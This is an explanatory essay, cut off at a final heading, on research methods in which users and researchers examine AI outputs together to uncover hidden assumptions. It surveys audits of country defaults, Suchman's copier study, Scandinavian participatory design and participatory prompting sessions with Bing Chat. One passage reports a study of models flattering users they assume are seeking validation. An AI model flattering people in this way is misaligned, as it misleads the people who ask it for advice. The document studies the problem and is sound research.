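# Examining AI outputs together with users to uncover hidden assumptions

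## What is a hidden assumption in an AI output, and why look for it with users?

Joint examination is a general name for research methods in which researchers and users of an AI system examine its outputs together to find the unstated assumptions in them. The methods come from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. Researchers apply them mainly to generative AI, which produces text or images in response to input text called a prompt. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and produce text.

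An assumption here is something about the user, the task or the world that an output relies on but does not state. The term does not imply that the AI holds beliefs. A practical way to find an assumption is to ask what would have to be true of a person for the answer to be useful to them. A misaligned assumption does not fit the user's situation, purpose or values. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) use a looser idea and ask participants to note any moment when what the AI did or assumed failed to match what made sense, felt right or seemed important. This approach also picks up plain errors, but it lets people report a poor fit before they can say what caused it.

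### An invented example

Suppose a woman writes to an AI assistant, "Help me make a budget for my family. We live in Nairobi." The assistant replies with a neat table in Kenyan shillings, and the sums add up.

| Line in the answer | What it takes for granted | Her situation |
|---|---|---|
| "Monthly net salary" | Income arrives once a month, in a known amount | She sells clothes at a market, and her takings change daily |
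| "Car loan repayment", under fixed costs | The household has a car and bought it on credit | She travels by minibus |
| "Partner's contribution" | Two parents share the costs | She raises two children with her own mother |

A fact-checker would find little to correct here, but a plan built on a fixed monthly sum doesn't help a person whose main difficulty is a bad week and who needs to know how much to put aside on a good day. The choice of shillings is also an assumption, but it fits. A bank clerk across town with a salary, a husband and a car on credit could find the same table excellent. Misalignment therefore depends on both the output and the person, so nobody can identify it from the output alone.

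In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested seven models for this kind of assumption, using 60 short prompts about public rules and services that named no country. They ran each prompt in English and Chinese under three settings for the background instructions, and a bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers applied. When the instructions demanded a single answer, 74.5% of replies to English prompts applied US rules and 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts applied Chinese rules. All seven models, four American and three Chinese, showed this pattern. A Chinese speaker living in Germany could therefore get a fluent account of rules that do not apply to her.

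In *LUCid*, Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested four models on questions whose right answer depends on a fact about the user. When that fact was the user's location, the models gave a suitable answer 99.7% of the time if they had it and 9.8% of the time if they had no information about the user. The second figure is less revealing than how the models answered, since no one can guess a stranger's country. Most answers assumed a US or other Western setting, when the models could have asked for the location or pointed out that it was missing.

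### Where the assumptions come from

Hidden assumptions probably come from the training data. Wang and Suresh suggest that English phrases such as "income tax" appear so often alongside the names of US agencies that a model is most likely to continue with US rules. They cite Meta's Llama 3, whose training text was only about 8% non-English. Similarly, if most household budgets on the web start with a monthly salary, a model's budget will tend to start with one too.

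A second source is the judgment of people who rated outputs. Developers commonly train models towards the answers that raters preferred. Arzberger and colleagues object that this merges many people's judgments into one signal and loses their disagreements. Raters also seldom know who asked the question. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) compared judgments of the same kinds of answers with and without details about the asker. When human and automated evaluators had these details, they based their verdicts on surface features such as style 5 to 7 percentage points less often. The experiment concerned the evaluation of models, not their training, but a rater who knows nothing about the market trader could easily reward her budget for being tidy.

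The developer's instructions come next, and they have more than one author. AI companies write documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes itself as directly shaping the behaviour of the company's Claude models, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec its formal framework for model behaviour. Businesses that build products on these models add further instructions, and OpenAI ranks the instructions by authority in case they conflict. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) concedes that some of its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts".

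Instructions can create an assumption without mentioning its subject. In the experiment by Wang and Suresh, asking for a single answer, without naming a country, raised the share of replies that committed to one country's rules from 37% to 76% in the American models and from 44% to 72% in the Chinese ones. Leaving something out of the instructions can also lead to assumptions. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe a travel assistant whose developer specified a friendly tone and forbade bookings but didn't tell it to remind users about visas. They call this underspecification, meaning that the prompt omits an essential requirement and so allows several valid but inconsistent behaviours. In 41.1% of the cases they tested, models met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of outputs, but a model update could change this. Between two 2024 versions of OpenAI's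 GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt did not ask for it. These models and percentages are now old, but they show that an assumption can appear in a product even when its developer has not changed the prompt.

The interface, meaning everything between the user and the model, determines which facts reach the model. Many assistants keep a memory of past conversations and search it for passages similar to the new question, but a relevant fact about the user's life is often in a conversation about something else. On the 895 hardest questions in the study by Okite and colleagues, a standard search method placed the relevant conversation among its top five results less than 1% of the time. Even when the model receives the right conversation, it may still overlook the relevant fact. In one case, the researchers supplied a conversation in which a user in Canada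 discussed the Dictionary of Canadian Biography and volunteering "here". When asked for the best law school in the country, the model named Harvard, Yale and Stanford.

Last, there are the details that the prompt left out. Malaviya and colleagues list the common ones, including the asker's expertise, location, age and cultural background, and the purpose, length and format of the answer. They examined 3,580 queries from five collections used to test language models, and three models all labeled 1,881 of these as needing more context. People leave out details even when the details are in front of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which people who had to pass on a complete instruction by chat conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. The woman in Nairobi has no complete instruction to copy from, and she may not think to mention that she lives with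 her mother, because that is simply how her family is.

An output does not show which of these sources produced it. Wang and Suresh state that their audit cannot separate the effects of training data, human feedback, translation and hidden adjustments by the vendor. A session with users cannot separate them either. It can establish that an assumption is present and does harm, but finding the cause requires other methods.

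### The assumptions that people bring

Users hold assumptions about the system too. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, studied why models flatter people who ask for personal advice. When the researchers prompted models to describe what such a user wanted, "seeking validation" was the most frequent two-word phrase in the replies. They then asked crowdworkers what kind of support they would expect when asking the same questions. For one set of statements that hint at a wish for reassurance, 94% of the answers named comfort or validation when the reply would come from a person, and 58% when it would come from an AI. The comparison is imperfect because one group judged what "the asker" was seeking while the other imagined asking the question themselves. In a further task with more closely matched wording, people still expected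 more information and practical help from an AI. This expectation can hide a misaligned assumption, because a reader who takes a reply for neutral information has less reason to wonder whom it was written for.

The researcher's assumptions about the user are harder to notice, since the researcher usually writes the questions. A researcher who marks a car loan in a Nairobi budget as a Western assumption is guessing about Nairobi, and the bank clerk would correct the guess. Published tests have the same weakness. *Theory Trace Card* (2026) argues that tests of a model's social or moral competence often rest on psychological theories developed in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A test that equates morality with avoiding harm to others will miss judgments based on honour or sanctity, even when experts apply it carefully.

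### What each party can see

The user knows the situation that the answer has to fit, and even careful experts can lack this knowledge. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Mack and colleagues in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated images and found that they repeatedly showed disabled people as lonely, sad and mostly in wheelchairs. Five of the seven industry practitioners whom Deng and colleagues interviewed said their own teams' blind spots were a key motivation for involving users.

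But users see little of the system. The woman in Nairobi has seen only one answer, so she cannot tell whether the car loan appears in every budget or appeared once by chance, or whether a user in Ohio gets the same table. Anyone who asks a question once, in one language, cannot see the language effect that Wang and Suresh found. Users also don't automatically apply what they know from their own lives. When Deng and colleagues had eleven people test an image generator for harmful biases, most did not draw on their own experience and identity until the researchers told them to. One participant found more to comment on once the prompts were about places where they had lived.

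Researchers can add a second prompt for comparison, a question about why a line feels wrong, and some knowledge of how the system works. Only the developer can see the full instructions and the training process, and the developer is often absent. The case for examining outputs together is that each group knows different things. Users need only know things about their own circumstances that the others would otherwise have to guess; they don't have to be right about everything.

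Clarifying questions work well for a gap that somebody already knows about, but someone first has to discover which details matter. OpenAI wants its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. Wang and Suresh recommend asking for the location when a question depends on local rules, though they warn that frequent questions become a burden. This advice does not reveal that daily income is also a gap, and a developer cannot cover every possibility in advance. Yang and colleagues found that performance could fall by 19% as they wrote more requirements into a prompt.

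### How joint examination differs from related methods

People interviewed about AI without a system present may give opinions and experiences that concern a machine that does not exist. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *It's like a rubber duck that talks back*, make a similar complaint about mock-ups and fictional designs, which can leave participants responding to a media caricature of AI. When participants help examine a real output, they can point to the line that does not fit.

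A usability test checks whether a person can complete a task on a working system with reasonable effort. The market trader might get her budget in a minute, call it clear, and discover only later that she cannot use it. In joint examination, the researcher and the user look at what the reply says and what it presupposes. The researcher takes a more active part than an observer would, and Drosos and colleagues acknowledge that this risks influencing participants too much.

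In an expert audit, such as Wang and Suresh's study, specialists run many inputs through a system and study the outputs. Their study yields rates and comparisons that no single user could produce. But it does not measure whether anyone notices the wrong country's rules or acts on them, and the experts chose in advance to look at countries.

Inspecting a model's internals involves the user even less. Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a score from the numbers inside a model as it processes a prompt. The predicted score for an assumption such as "the user is seeking validation" is v·h + b, where h is the average of those numbers at one layer, and the probe learns the direction v and the constant b from examples. Adding a multiple of v to the model's internal numbers while it writes strengthens the assumption, and subtracting it weakens the assumption. Weakening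 "seeking validation" made replies less flattering. The result for one of the nine dimensions contradicted the researchers' prediction, and they caution that a direction may capture features of wording that merely accompany the assumption. The technique also requires access to the model's internals and a list of assumptions to look for. Only the person who wrote the prompt can settle whether they wanted reassurance.

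Users and researchers can examine the same outputs through three kinds of method. In participatory prompting, a researcher helps a participant put a real problem to a working AI system, and both reflect on each reply. In misalignment diaries and workshops, participants record replies that did not fit and later work out with others why the mismatch mattered. In user-led audits, people test a system themselves by choosing the inputs, comparing the outputs and reporting the problems they find.

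## Which earlier methods in human-computer interaction led here?

Researchers worked with users to uncover unstated assumptions in computer systems long before LLMs existed. Examining AI outputs with users takes its main ideas from four lines of work, which began in Scandinavian trade unions, a Xerox laboratory, studies of people at their jobs and a dispute within artificial intelligence. Two smaller techniques, the pluralistic walkthrough and the Wizard-of-Oz study, also contributed.

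### Scandinavian participatory design

Participatory design, in which the people who will use a system take part in designing it, began as workplace politics. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to do its own research on the computer systems that employers were using to plan and control work. According to Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*, the union first copied the usual format of a management study, but its members could not apply the results in their factories. The project then swapped the roles, with union branches at four workplaces choosing the problems, groups of workers meeting at least twice a week to study them, and the researchers helping. A national agreement in 1975 gave workers' representatives access to documentation on software and hardware and required management to explain its plans in language that non-specialists could understand.

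This kind of study uncovered a hidden assumption at a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, where the Swedish State Railways planned to introduce a system called ISA-KLAR. Management's project groups interviewed the repair workers, broke their tasks into small steps and combined these with a database of timings from several big companies. The resulting work orders listed steps such as fetching two tools, crawling into position and removing a cotter pin. The union asked researchers from a project named DEMOS to check the timings. As they talked, workers and researchers agreed that it mattered far more whether the system would take the skill out of repair work. Accurate timings would not have settled that, because the problem was the assumption that someone outside the shop could plan a repair in every detail. The workers did their own investigation and found that they lost too much time searching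 for tools and spare parts. Repair workers later designed an alternative in which everybody learned every task and teams planned their own work.

These projects could influence how an employer introduced a system, but the systems on the market left little choice. In 1981 researchers and the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union therefore started UTOPIA, a project to design new tools for laying out newspaper pages and processing images. Five union members, four in Stockholm and one in Aarhus, worked with computer scientists and social researchers, according to *Co-operative Design* by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues.

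The two groups began by teaching each other. They visited workplaces with older and newer equipment, research laboratories and vendors. The researchers interviewed the typographers and drew diagrams of how information flowed through their work, with little success. A typographer could name the knife, the galley and the page ground and recite the order in which he placed text on a page, but he could not put into words how he handled the knife or what made a layout good. Ehn borrows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's comparison between a person who knows the height of Mont Blanc, who can state it, and a person who knows how a clarinet sounds, who cannot describe the sound.

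The researchers then built mock-ups, which look roughly like a future tool but don't work. They made computer mice out of wood and menus out of paper, and they simulated work processes with sequences of colour slides. The typographers used these props to lay out pages. A typographer could say that the screen needed to show a full double page, and he could demonstrate what he meant by cropping a picture. As he worked, he could also tell which versions of the design let him produce a balanced page.

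The best-known mock-up was an empty cardboard box with "desktop laser printer" written on top. In 1982 such printers existed only in advanced research laboratories, and the typographers had never heard of them. The box reminded them of the proof machine they had used in the days of lead type, so they could consider how a cheap printer would affect their work. In Ehn's view, a mock-up is useful because it reminds people of earlier experience, and how accurately it depicts the future matters much less.

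Joint examination keeps the idea that people can show what they know by working on something concrete. But the typographers' cardboard box was empty, so they supplied the details from their own experience. An AI-generated budget already contains details drawn from other people's lives, and its fluency may make it harder to challenge than a cardboard mock-up.

The evidence for mock-ups comes from people who ran the project, and they compared methods only while working with one small group. UTOPIA also had little commercial success. The vendor ran short of capital and sold the rights to a company mainly interested in image processing. Ehn admits that most users in these projects found design work boring, sometimes enough to stop taking part. Bødker and colleagues recall from a later project at Denmark's labour inspectorate how easily a friendly atmosphere can hide questions of power. Critics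 of token participation now raise the same worry about AI.

### A photocopier and its users

Participatory design involves users before a system is finished. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, published as a Xerox report in 1985 and as a book in 1987, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman instead studied people who could not get a working machine to do what they wanted. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, calls the book a landmark among challenges to the assumptions of AI and cognitive science.

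This work started with a complaint that a Xerox copier was too complicated, which puzzled the machine's designers. Suchman watched new users in offices for about 20 hours. She could see that they were confused, but she was confused too, and concluded that she needed video recordings to understand why.

For the main study she used a copier with an "expert help system" that displayed instructions on a screen. The system first displayed questions about the user's original and the copies they wanted, then used the answers to select a plan, a fixed series of steps. Sensors detected a few physical changes, such as a cover being opened, and the user could also select options on the screen. After each change, the program checked the plan backwards from the last step until it found the step that still needed doing, then displayed its instruction.

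This design assumed that users' answers at the start would continue to describe what they were trying to do, and that an action matching an instruction meant they had understood it.

Suchman gave first-time users copying jobs that she had already seen cause trouble, and left them alone with a camera running. She encouraged people to work in pairs, since two people have to tell each other what they think is going on. She then arranged each transcript in four columns: the users' actions that the machine could not detect, including everything they said; the actions it could detect; the machine's visible response; and the designers' rationale for that response.

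In one session, two users wanted two-sided copies of a bound document. The copier could not make these directly, so they first had to open a part called the Bound Document Aid and make a loose master copy. They did, but the pages of their two-sided copies came out in the wrong order. They tried again without changing the job description. The table below simplifies what followed.

| Users' actions that the machine could not detect | Users' actions that it could detect | What the screen displayed | Rationale in the design |
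|---|---|---|---|
| They agree that they have "done all that" and wait | None | Instructions to open the aid | The job is to copy a bound document, and the aid is closed |
| One suggests pretending to do the step again | They open the aid | Instructions to place the document | The aid is open, so placing the document comes next |
| They hope that closing it will count as finishing | They close the aid | Instructions to open the aid | The aid is closed again, so the plan returns to that step |

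The pair finally changed their answer about whether the original was bound, which gave the copier a new job that fitted their next step. They had not misread any instruction. Their first answer still described their overall aim but no longer the next step, and the copier had no record of what they had done in between.

Another pair of users had asked for five copies and got one. The single copy was correct, because it was the first page of the master, but they took it for a failure. "What do we do then?" one of them said. They wanted to know how to fix the problem, but the machine's sensors had registered a copy and no sign of trouble, and it was designed to treat every pause as a request for the next step.

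Assumptions can also go unnoticed because the machine happens to respond well. One user was asking where the Bound Document Aid was when a picture of it appeared on the screen. The display had changed because an internal process had finished, not because of the question. Suchman connects users' readiness to find sense in a response with an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. Students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counsellor answered at random. The students still found advice in the answers. If an answer contradicted an earlier one, they supposed that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had a deeper reason.

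This experiment points to two risks for joint examination. Users may explain away an AI output that doesn't fit and never report it. When they do report one, they may have constructed their explanation of what the AI "was thinking" themselves, just as Garfinkel's students constructed the advice they found.

Suchman compared two interpretations of the same events rather than scoring users' moves as correct or erroneous, as a usability test would. She also kept a recording that others could use to check her interpretation. Because she picked tasks she knew were difficult, her cases cannot show how often such trouble occurs.

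She still had a large influence on designers. Anderson's essay on ethnography and system design credits her with making the case for observing ordinary users closely, in addition to using the abstract models of "the user" that designers relied on. *Technomethodology* (1996) also describes her argument as a significant influence on many designers.

### Interpreting work with the user, and listening to pairs

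In contextual inquiry, the researcher interprets the user's work while the user is there to object, whereas Suchman interpreted her recordings after the users had left. Karen Holtzblatt, John Whiteside and colleagues developed the method at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation in the 1980s, and Hugh Beyer and Holtzblatt made it part of a larger design process in their book *Contextual Design* (1998). Bødker and colleagues name Contextual Design among the later methods that UTOPIA's way of working influenced.

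A session usually lasts two or three hours and takes place at the user's workplace. After a short conversation about the job, the researcher explains that the user should carry on with real tasks and expect interruptions. Beyer and Holtzblatt compare the researcher to an apprentice and the user to a master craftsman, who teaches by commenting on the work while doing it. The researcher watches, asks about particular actions and says aloud what those actions seem to mean. At the end, the researcher summarizes what they have learned, and the user corrects the summary.

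Saying the interpretation aloud to the user matters most for finding assumptions. Beyer and Holtzblatt give the example of a woman who kept a sheet of account names and numbers beside her screen while she used an accounting program. She may have had trouble remembering the numbers, in which case the program should help her look them up, or the numbers may have been a leftover from paper accounting that she no longer needed. A designer who saw the sheet but didn't check with her would have to guess, and each guess leads to a different product. Beyer and Holtzblatt also advise researchers to treat a hesitant "could be" as a no, since people seldom contradict a visitor directly.

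This precaution may not be enough, because the person who asks the questions has a good deal of control over the answers. Suchman discusses studies of medical interviews in which 99% of physicians' utterances were questions. Howard Beckman and Richard Frankel found that physicians started to test a hypothesis as soon as a patient mentioned a symptom, which left the patient little chance to mention another. Patients' real concerns therefore came up only at the end of the visit, and physicians complained that patients had hidden them. A researcher who seizes on the first odd line in an AI output could have the same effect on a user. This risk matters because participatory prompting later built a contextual inquiry into its sessions.

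Researchers can hear how people reason without constantly questioning them by having them work in pairs. Someone thinking aloud alone tends to fall silent or start explaining things for the researcher's benefit, whereas two people solving a problem together have to explain themselves to each other. In *Constructive interaction and the iterative process of understanding* (1986), Naomi Miyake asked pairs of people to work out how a sewing machine makes a stitch, recorded their conversations and analysed them by level of explanation.

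The problem is harder than it looks because the upper thread has to pass around the lower one, but neither thread has a free end at that point. Miyake found that understanding came in cycles, in which people who felt they understood could find a moment later that they did not. A pair would agree, for instance, that the upper thread makes a loop around the whole bobbin that holds the lower thread. That explained the stitch at one level but raised the question of how the loop gets past whatever holds the bobbin in place.

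The partner with more to say about the current point tended to lead, while the other watched and criticised. People rarely criticised their own explanations, so a partner who understood less could still help by asking about something the leader had taken for granted. Claire O'Malley, Stephen Draper and Mary Riley had already, in 1984, proposed constructive interaction as a way to study computer users.

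Miyake analysed only a few pairs in detail, and they could eventually reach a correct explanation of how a sewing machine works, whereas there is no such answer to whether a budget suits a household. Her division of labour applies better here than her task does. A researcher who knows nothing about market trading can ask a trader why a monthly total is no use to her, and the trader may then explain something that had seemed too obvious to mention. But Miyake's partners were roughly equals, while the researcher and trader are not, so the trader may hesitate to criticise the researcher's explanations in turn.

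### Questioning a field's own assumptions

The copier's designers took from AI research the idea that people act by carrying out plans. The idea was so common there in the 1980s that few people saw it as an assumption. Suchman criticised it as an anthropologist, and Philip Agre, who trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, criticised it as someone who built AI programs. Agre later called his approach critical technical practice, meaning that people who build technology should also examine the ideas they build with.

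In this approach, a researcher identifies a field's central metaphors, looks for what they leave at the margins, makes that central instead, and builds something on that basis. In AI the central metaphor was the plan. Agre kept detailed notes on his daily routines and noticed how much his actions depended on his surroundings at that moment, which planning researchers treated as a complication.

He and David Chapman then wrote Pengi (1987), a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. The bees move unpredictably, so a long plan soon goes out of date. Pengi made no plans and kept no full inventory of the objects in the game. It tracked things by their role in what it was doing, such as "the bee I am chasing", whereas a conventional program might have given every bee its own label. Pengi showed that a program could act sensibly without planning, and so that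 planning was a choice AI researchers had made. But it worked in one game and did not prove that people manage without plans.

Phoebe Sengers, Kirsten Boehner, Shay David and Joseph Kaye brought this approach into human-computer interaction in *Reflective Design* (2005). They argued that designers should look for the unconscious values in their technology and methods. While Agre's critique was mainly a task for technical researchers, Sengers and colleagues wanted users to take part in the reflection. They also wanted technology to leave people room to doubt and reinterpret it.

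Designers of communication technology, for example, commonly assumed that people feel closer when a system carries more information, such as video in place of text. Kaye and another group of colleagues instead gave couples who lived apart a small circle on their computer screens. When one partner clicked it, the other's circle turned red and then slowly faded. They could send nothing else through it. The couples kept logs with open-ended questions about the experience, and they described a click as a sign of affection or as something that called for a reply. A short trial with a few couples cannot show how long the effect would last, but it was enough to cast doubt on the assumption.

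In this tradition, researchers examine their own ideas as part of the study. In a session on AI outputs, those include their idea of a good answer. For example, a researcher who assumes that a helpful answer is always specific may never ask whether the user would have preferred a clarifying question from the AI.

### Group reviews and simulated systems

The pluralistic walkthrough, which Randolph Bias described in 1994, brings users, developers and usability specialists into one room. They go through printed screens of a product in the order a user would see them. For each screen, everyone writes down what they would do as a user before anybody speaks. The users then talk first, so that the experts do not influence them, and the developers explain the design last. The written answers preserve disagreements that a discussion might hide. But the printed screens follow a single path through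 the product, so participants cannot explore other paths.

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, participants use what they think is a computer system while a hidden person supplies the replies. This method let researchers study conversations with computers before computers could hold one. J. F. Kelley named the method in the early 1980s while developing a calendar program that accepted ordinary English. He supplied the program's replies himself at first, and did less as the software improved. Suchman's review of previous research describes an earlier, related study in which Barbara Grosz analysed dialogues between two people as one guided the other through assembling an air compressor. The two had a limited view of each other, to simulate talking to a computer.

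Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person writes the system's replies, are good at revealing what people would ask for. They cannot reveal an AI model's assumptions, because the replies contain the hidden person's assumptions instead. Researchers with a working LLM no longer need someone to play the system.

### What generative AI changed

The copier always displayed the same instruction in the same state, so anyone who repeated the users' actions would have reached the same screen. LLMs usually choose each next word with some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers, and a packet of printed screens cannot include them all. A researcher with the transcript of a single session therefore cannot tell an assumption that recurs from one that appeared by chance any better than the woman in Nairobi can.

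Much of Suchman's fourth column is blank for an LLM. She could fill it in because the designers had written their assumptions into the program as steps and requirements, even if they had never thought of them as assumptions. Probably nobody at an AI company wrote down that a family budget starts with a monthly salary, so a researcher has to infer that assumption from the outputs, keeping Garfinkel's students in mind. Asking the model why it included a line only produces another output, which may give a plausible explanation that isn't the actual cause.

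Suchman's first column would also be different for an LLM. The copier could not register anything its users said. An LLM processes whatever they type, so the pair with the bound document could have told it that the master copy was ready. The system still doesn't receive what users don't think to mention. Suchman could choose tasks from the small number of jobs the copier did, but people use LLMs for purposes that no developer has listed, which is a good reason to let participants bring their own tasks.

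Finally, users now enter the process much later. UTOPIA's typographers could discuss a laser printer years before one reached their workplace, whereas people who examine an LLM's outputs are usually dealing with a product already in use, and the developer may replace the model before they finish. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) argue that training the largest models requires capital and scale beyond the reach of any community-based process, and that participatory design has the most influence on systems built on top of these models. They also argue that an AI system's design "cannot be finalized up front" and that the people it affects should help to monitor and adapt it.

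## How does a participatory prompting session work, and what has it found?

Sarkar, Drosos and colleagues (2023) introduced these researcher-guided sessions with a working AI system in *Participatory prompting*, presented as work in progress at the annual workshop of the Psychology of Programming Interest Group (PPIG). They wanted to learn where generative AI could help people who analyse data in spreadsheets. Hidden assumptions were at most a side interest, so only some of the findings are relevant here.

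In 2023 few spreadsheet users had made generative AI part of their work, so researchers had little to observe or ask about. A custom prototype would have been expensive and covered only a few uses. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, the hidden person playing the system might promise things that no real system could do. Public chatbots were real systems and needed no engineering, but most people did not know how to write good prompts, and bad ones could easily waste an hour-long session. Sarkar and colleagues therefore had the researcher write the prompts. This works well for finding useful applications but less well for finding hidden assumptions, because a good prompt leaves the system less to assume.

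### Choosing a system and preparing prompts

The researchers first have to choose one AI product to stand in for generative AI in general. Sarkar and colleagues compared OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing Chat and the OpenAI Playground, a page where developers test models. They entered queries that a participant might bring and discussed how someone would react to each reply. The Playground came closest to a model's raw output and let them adjust settings such as randomness. The others were consumer products, with their makers' own instructions and filters added. They chose Bing Chat, although it erased a conversation after 15 turns, because it was the only one designed to search the web for its answers, which they found made its suggestions more useful. They also considered reliability, since an outage could ruin a session.

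An odd assumption is harder to trace to its source in a consumer product. Drosos and colleagues, who did their research at Microsoft, say that even the exact nature of Bing Chat's conversation modes is proprietary.

The researchers then prepare prompting strategies, which are mostly short phrases to add to a participant's request. Three researchers spent four weeks trying Bing Chat on tasks from their own lives, such as analysing a poem, picking a bar for an evening with colleagues and choosing a car. They noted where the replies fell short and which added words helped. Bing Chat did not always give its sources, but adding "cite your sources" made it more likely to. It tended to list several possible analyses without helping the user choose, and adding "justify your answer" improved that. It could draw tables but often didn't until the researchers asked for an example table. Sarkar and colleagues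 call this a craft practice of trial and error, and expect another team would have ended up with a different list.

The participant supplies the problem. The researcher asks for a recent, reasonably complex decision that involved several criteria or sources. Asking before the session is preferable because it avoids spending the hour looking for a suitable decision. Some people bring a spreadsheet they already use, and others bring a problem they have never tried to solve with a spreadsheet.

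### One turn, in five steps

The published script takes an hour. After five minutes of introductions, the researcher and participant talk for ten minutes about how the participant makes decisions with data. They spend the next half-hour on the AI system, in turns of five steps:

1. The participant says what they want to ask.
2. The researcher rewrites the request with the help of the prepared strategies and sends it.
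3. The participant reads the reply on a shared screen.
4. The researcher asks the participant to reflect on it.
5. The researcher helps the participant decide what to ask next.

For the fourth step, Sarkar and colleagues suggest asking the participant whether the reply is useful, whether anything is confusing or surprising, and whether anything is wrong or misleading. They follow each of the first two questions with "why or why not?" To move on, the researcher can ask what information is missing, what the participant would like to know next, or whether they would now ask the question differently.

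The question about surprise is probably the best of these for finding assumptions, since people tend to be surprised when a reply contains an assumption they don't share. But they won't be surprised by an assumption they already hold. None of the questions is directly about the reply's assumptions about the participant, so a researcher studying those would have to add one.

In the last fifteen minutes, the researcher interviews the participant about the experience, including any barriers and how such a tool would fit into their work. The researcher may also show mock-ups of new designs. Sarkar and colleagues expect the answers to be more realistic than usual because the participant has just used a working system.

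Drosos and colleagues distinguish two roles for the researcher. A relay writes and sends the prompts, as in the steps above, while a guide lets the participant type and discusses their thinking with them. Drosos and colleagues used the relay format, which saves time, makes typing speed irrelevant and avoids dead ends.

The guide has an advantage over the relay in finding hidden assumptions. If the market trader in Nairobi types her own request, she leaves out that her takings change daily, and the reply assumes a monthly salary. A skilled relay would probably ask how often she earns money and put the answer in the prompt. She would get a better budget, but neither of them would learn what the system assumes when the prompt leaves this out.

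### What two pilot sessions changed

Sarkar and colleagues tried the protocol on two people who used spreadsheets at work. Each completed five or six turns. Many of the changes the researchers then made to the protocol corrected their own expectations. They had expected people to think of a suitable problem on the spot, but the problem had to be hard enough to need AI and simple enough to explain in a paragraph, so they added more questions to help. They had also used phrases such as "data-driven decision-making", which participants did not understand.

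At first they ran Bing Chat in its "precise" mode, expecting short replies to leave time for more turns and contain fewer made-up claims. But people spent little of the time reading and most of it reflecting and choosing the next request. They switched to the "creative" mode because its longer replies gave people more to talk about and seemed to contain no more made-up claims.

Participants first thought of typing short, search-engine-style queries, which left out most of their situation and purpose. The researchers added an explanation that requests could be longer and conversational, and suggested that anyone still stuck imagine bouncing ideas off a colleague. Participants also lost interest when an early reply was generic, so the researchers added questions to the script about how to improve the request. After one participant wanted pictures but did not know to ask for them in the prompt,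 the researchers began checking beforehand what kind of output each person expected.

The other changes were smaller. Information from one reply was sometimes missing from the next, so prompts began to refer back to earlier output. Participants could leave the chat to check a source. When someone suggested something the system might usefully do, the researcher could now try it.

One participant doubted that Bing Chat had taken in everything in the prompt and saw no way to check. The researcher presumably couldn't check either, since a reply that doesn't reflect a fact looks much the same whether the system never processed the fact or gave it no weight. Sarkar and colleagues list this doubt among the pilot's insights, but they don't call any of those insights findings because the pilot had only two participants.

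### Fifteen spreadsheet users and Bing Chat

For the main study, Drosos and colleagues recruited fifteen other spreadsheet users, seven living in Africa, five in North America and three in Europe. Eight were students or doctoral candidates. Three had never tried generative AI and five used it regularly. The researcher met each participant by video call, shared the screen and typed into Bing Chat. The participant could take control to scroll through or explore the replies.

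The tasks ranged from comparing bike-sharing customers to looking for a flat. Each took between two and seven turns, for a total of 67. The researcher's contribution varied widely. Some participants dictated a request and the researcher typed it word for word. In other cases the researcher added the column headings of a spreadsheet, or a phrase from the prepared list. When people could not put their need into words, the researcher wrote a request and asked whether it captured what they meant.

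One of the shorter sessions was with an anthropology doctoral candidate who had heard of generative AI but never tried it. The candidate had a spreadsheet of cooperative behaviour in tales, with entries such as "brother saved brother", and wanted to sort them into categories. The researcher's prompt described the spreadsheet and ended, "Explain how to use a spreadsheet for this with an example." Bing Chat suggested several options, including Excel's programming language, the statistics program SPSS and thematic analysis, a method of finding recurring themes in text. It then showed how thematic analysis might work on an example table.

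In the second turn, the participant picked out the suggestion about SPSS and asked how to do the same in R, a programming language for statistics. Bing Chat produced R code with a plain explanation of each part. In the third turn, they asked for the same code with "Hamilton's categories of biological cooperation". They were satisfied with the result, and the task ended.

The session probably succeeded as a demonstration of what the AI could do, but the request for a spreadsheet solution came at least partly from the researchers. The last sentence of the first prompt appears word for word in the list of strategies that Sarkar and colleagues had prepared, and it also ends another participant's first prompt. The participant in this session dropped the request at the first opportunity. Thematic analysis did not suit their data. They remarked that the system would have needed more context to rule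 it out, but the published account does not describe any attempt to find out what Bing Chat had taken their data to be. Their satisfaction with the code is weak evidence that it worked, because they had learned only a little programming and never used it.

Across the sessions, participants liked that Bing Chat gathered information for them, suggested analyses they had not considered and gave step-by-step instructions. One contrasted it with search engines, whose many results they found messy. Several learned spreadsheet functions. Another anthropology student compared it to the rubber duck that some programmers explain their faulty code to, because describing a problem aloud is often enough to see the answer. Drosos and colleagues infer that the system may help people think even when its reply contains nothing new.

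They sorted the difficulties into three groups. People struggled to say what they wanted and to work out which background facts mattered. They also struggled to use replies that were too long, incomplete, badly formatted or full of unfamiliar terms. Finally, they had to check the replies. One participant had found a function in generated code that looked real but did not exist. Another found that checking every citation could take longer than finding the sources without help.

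### Which findings concern assumptions?

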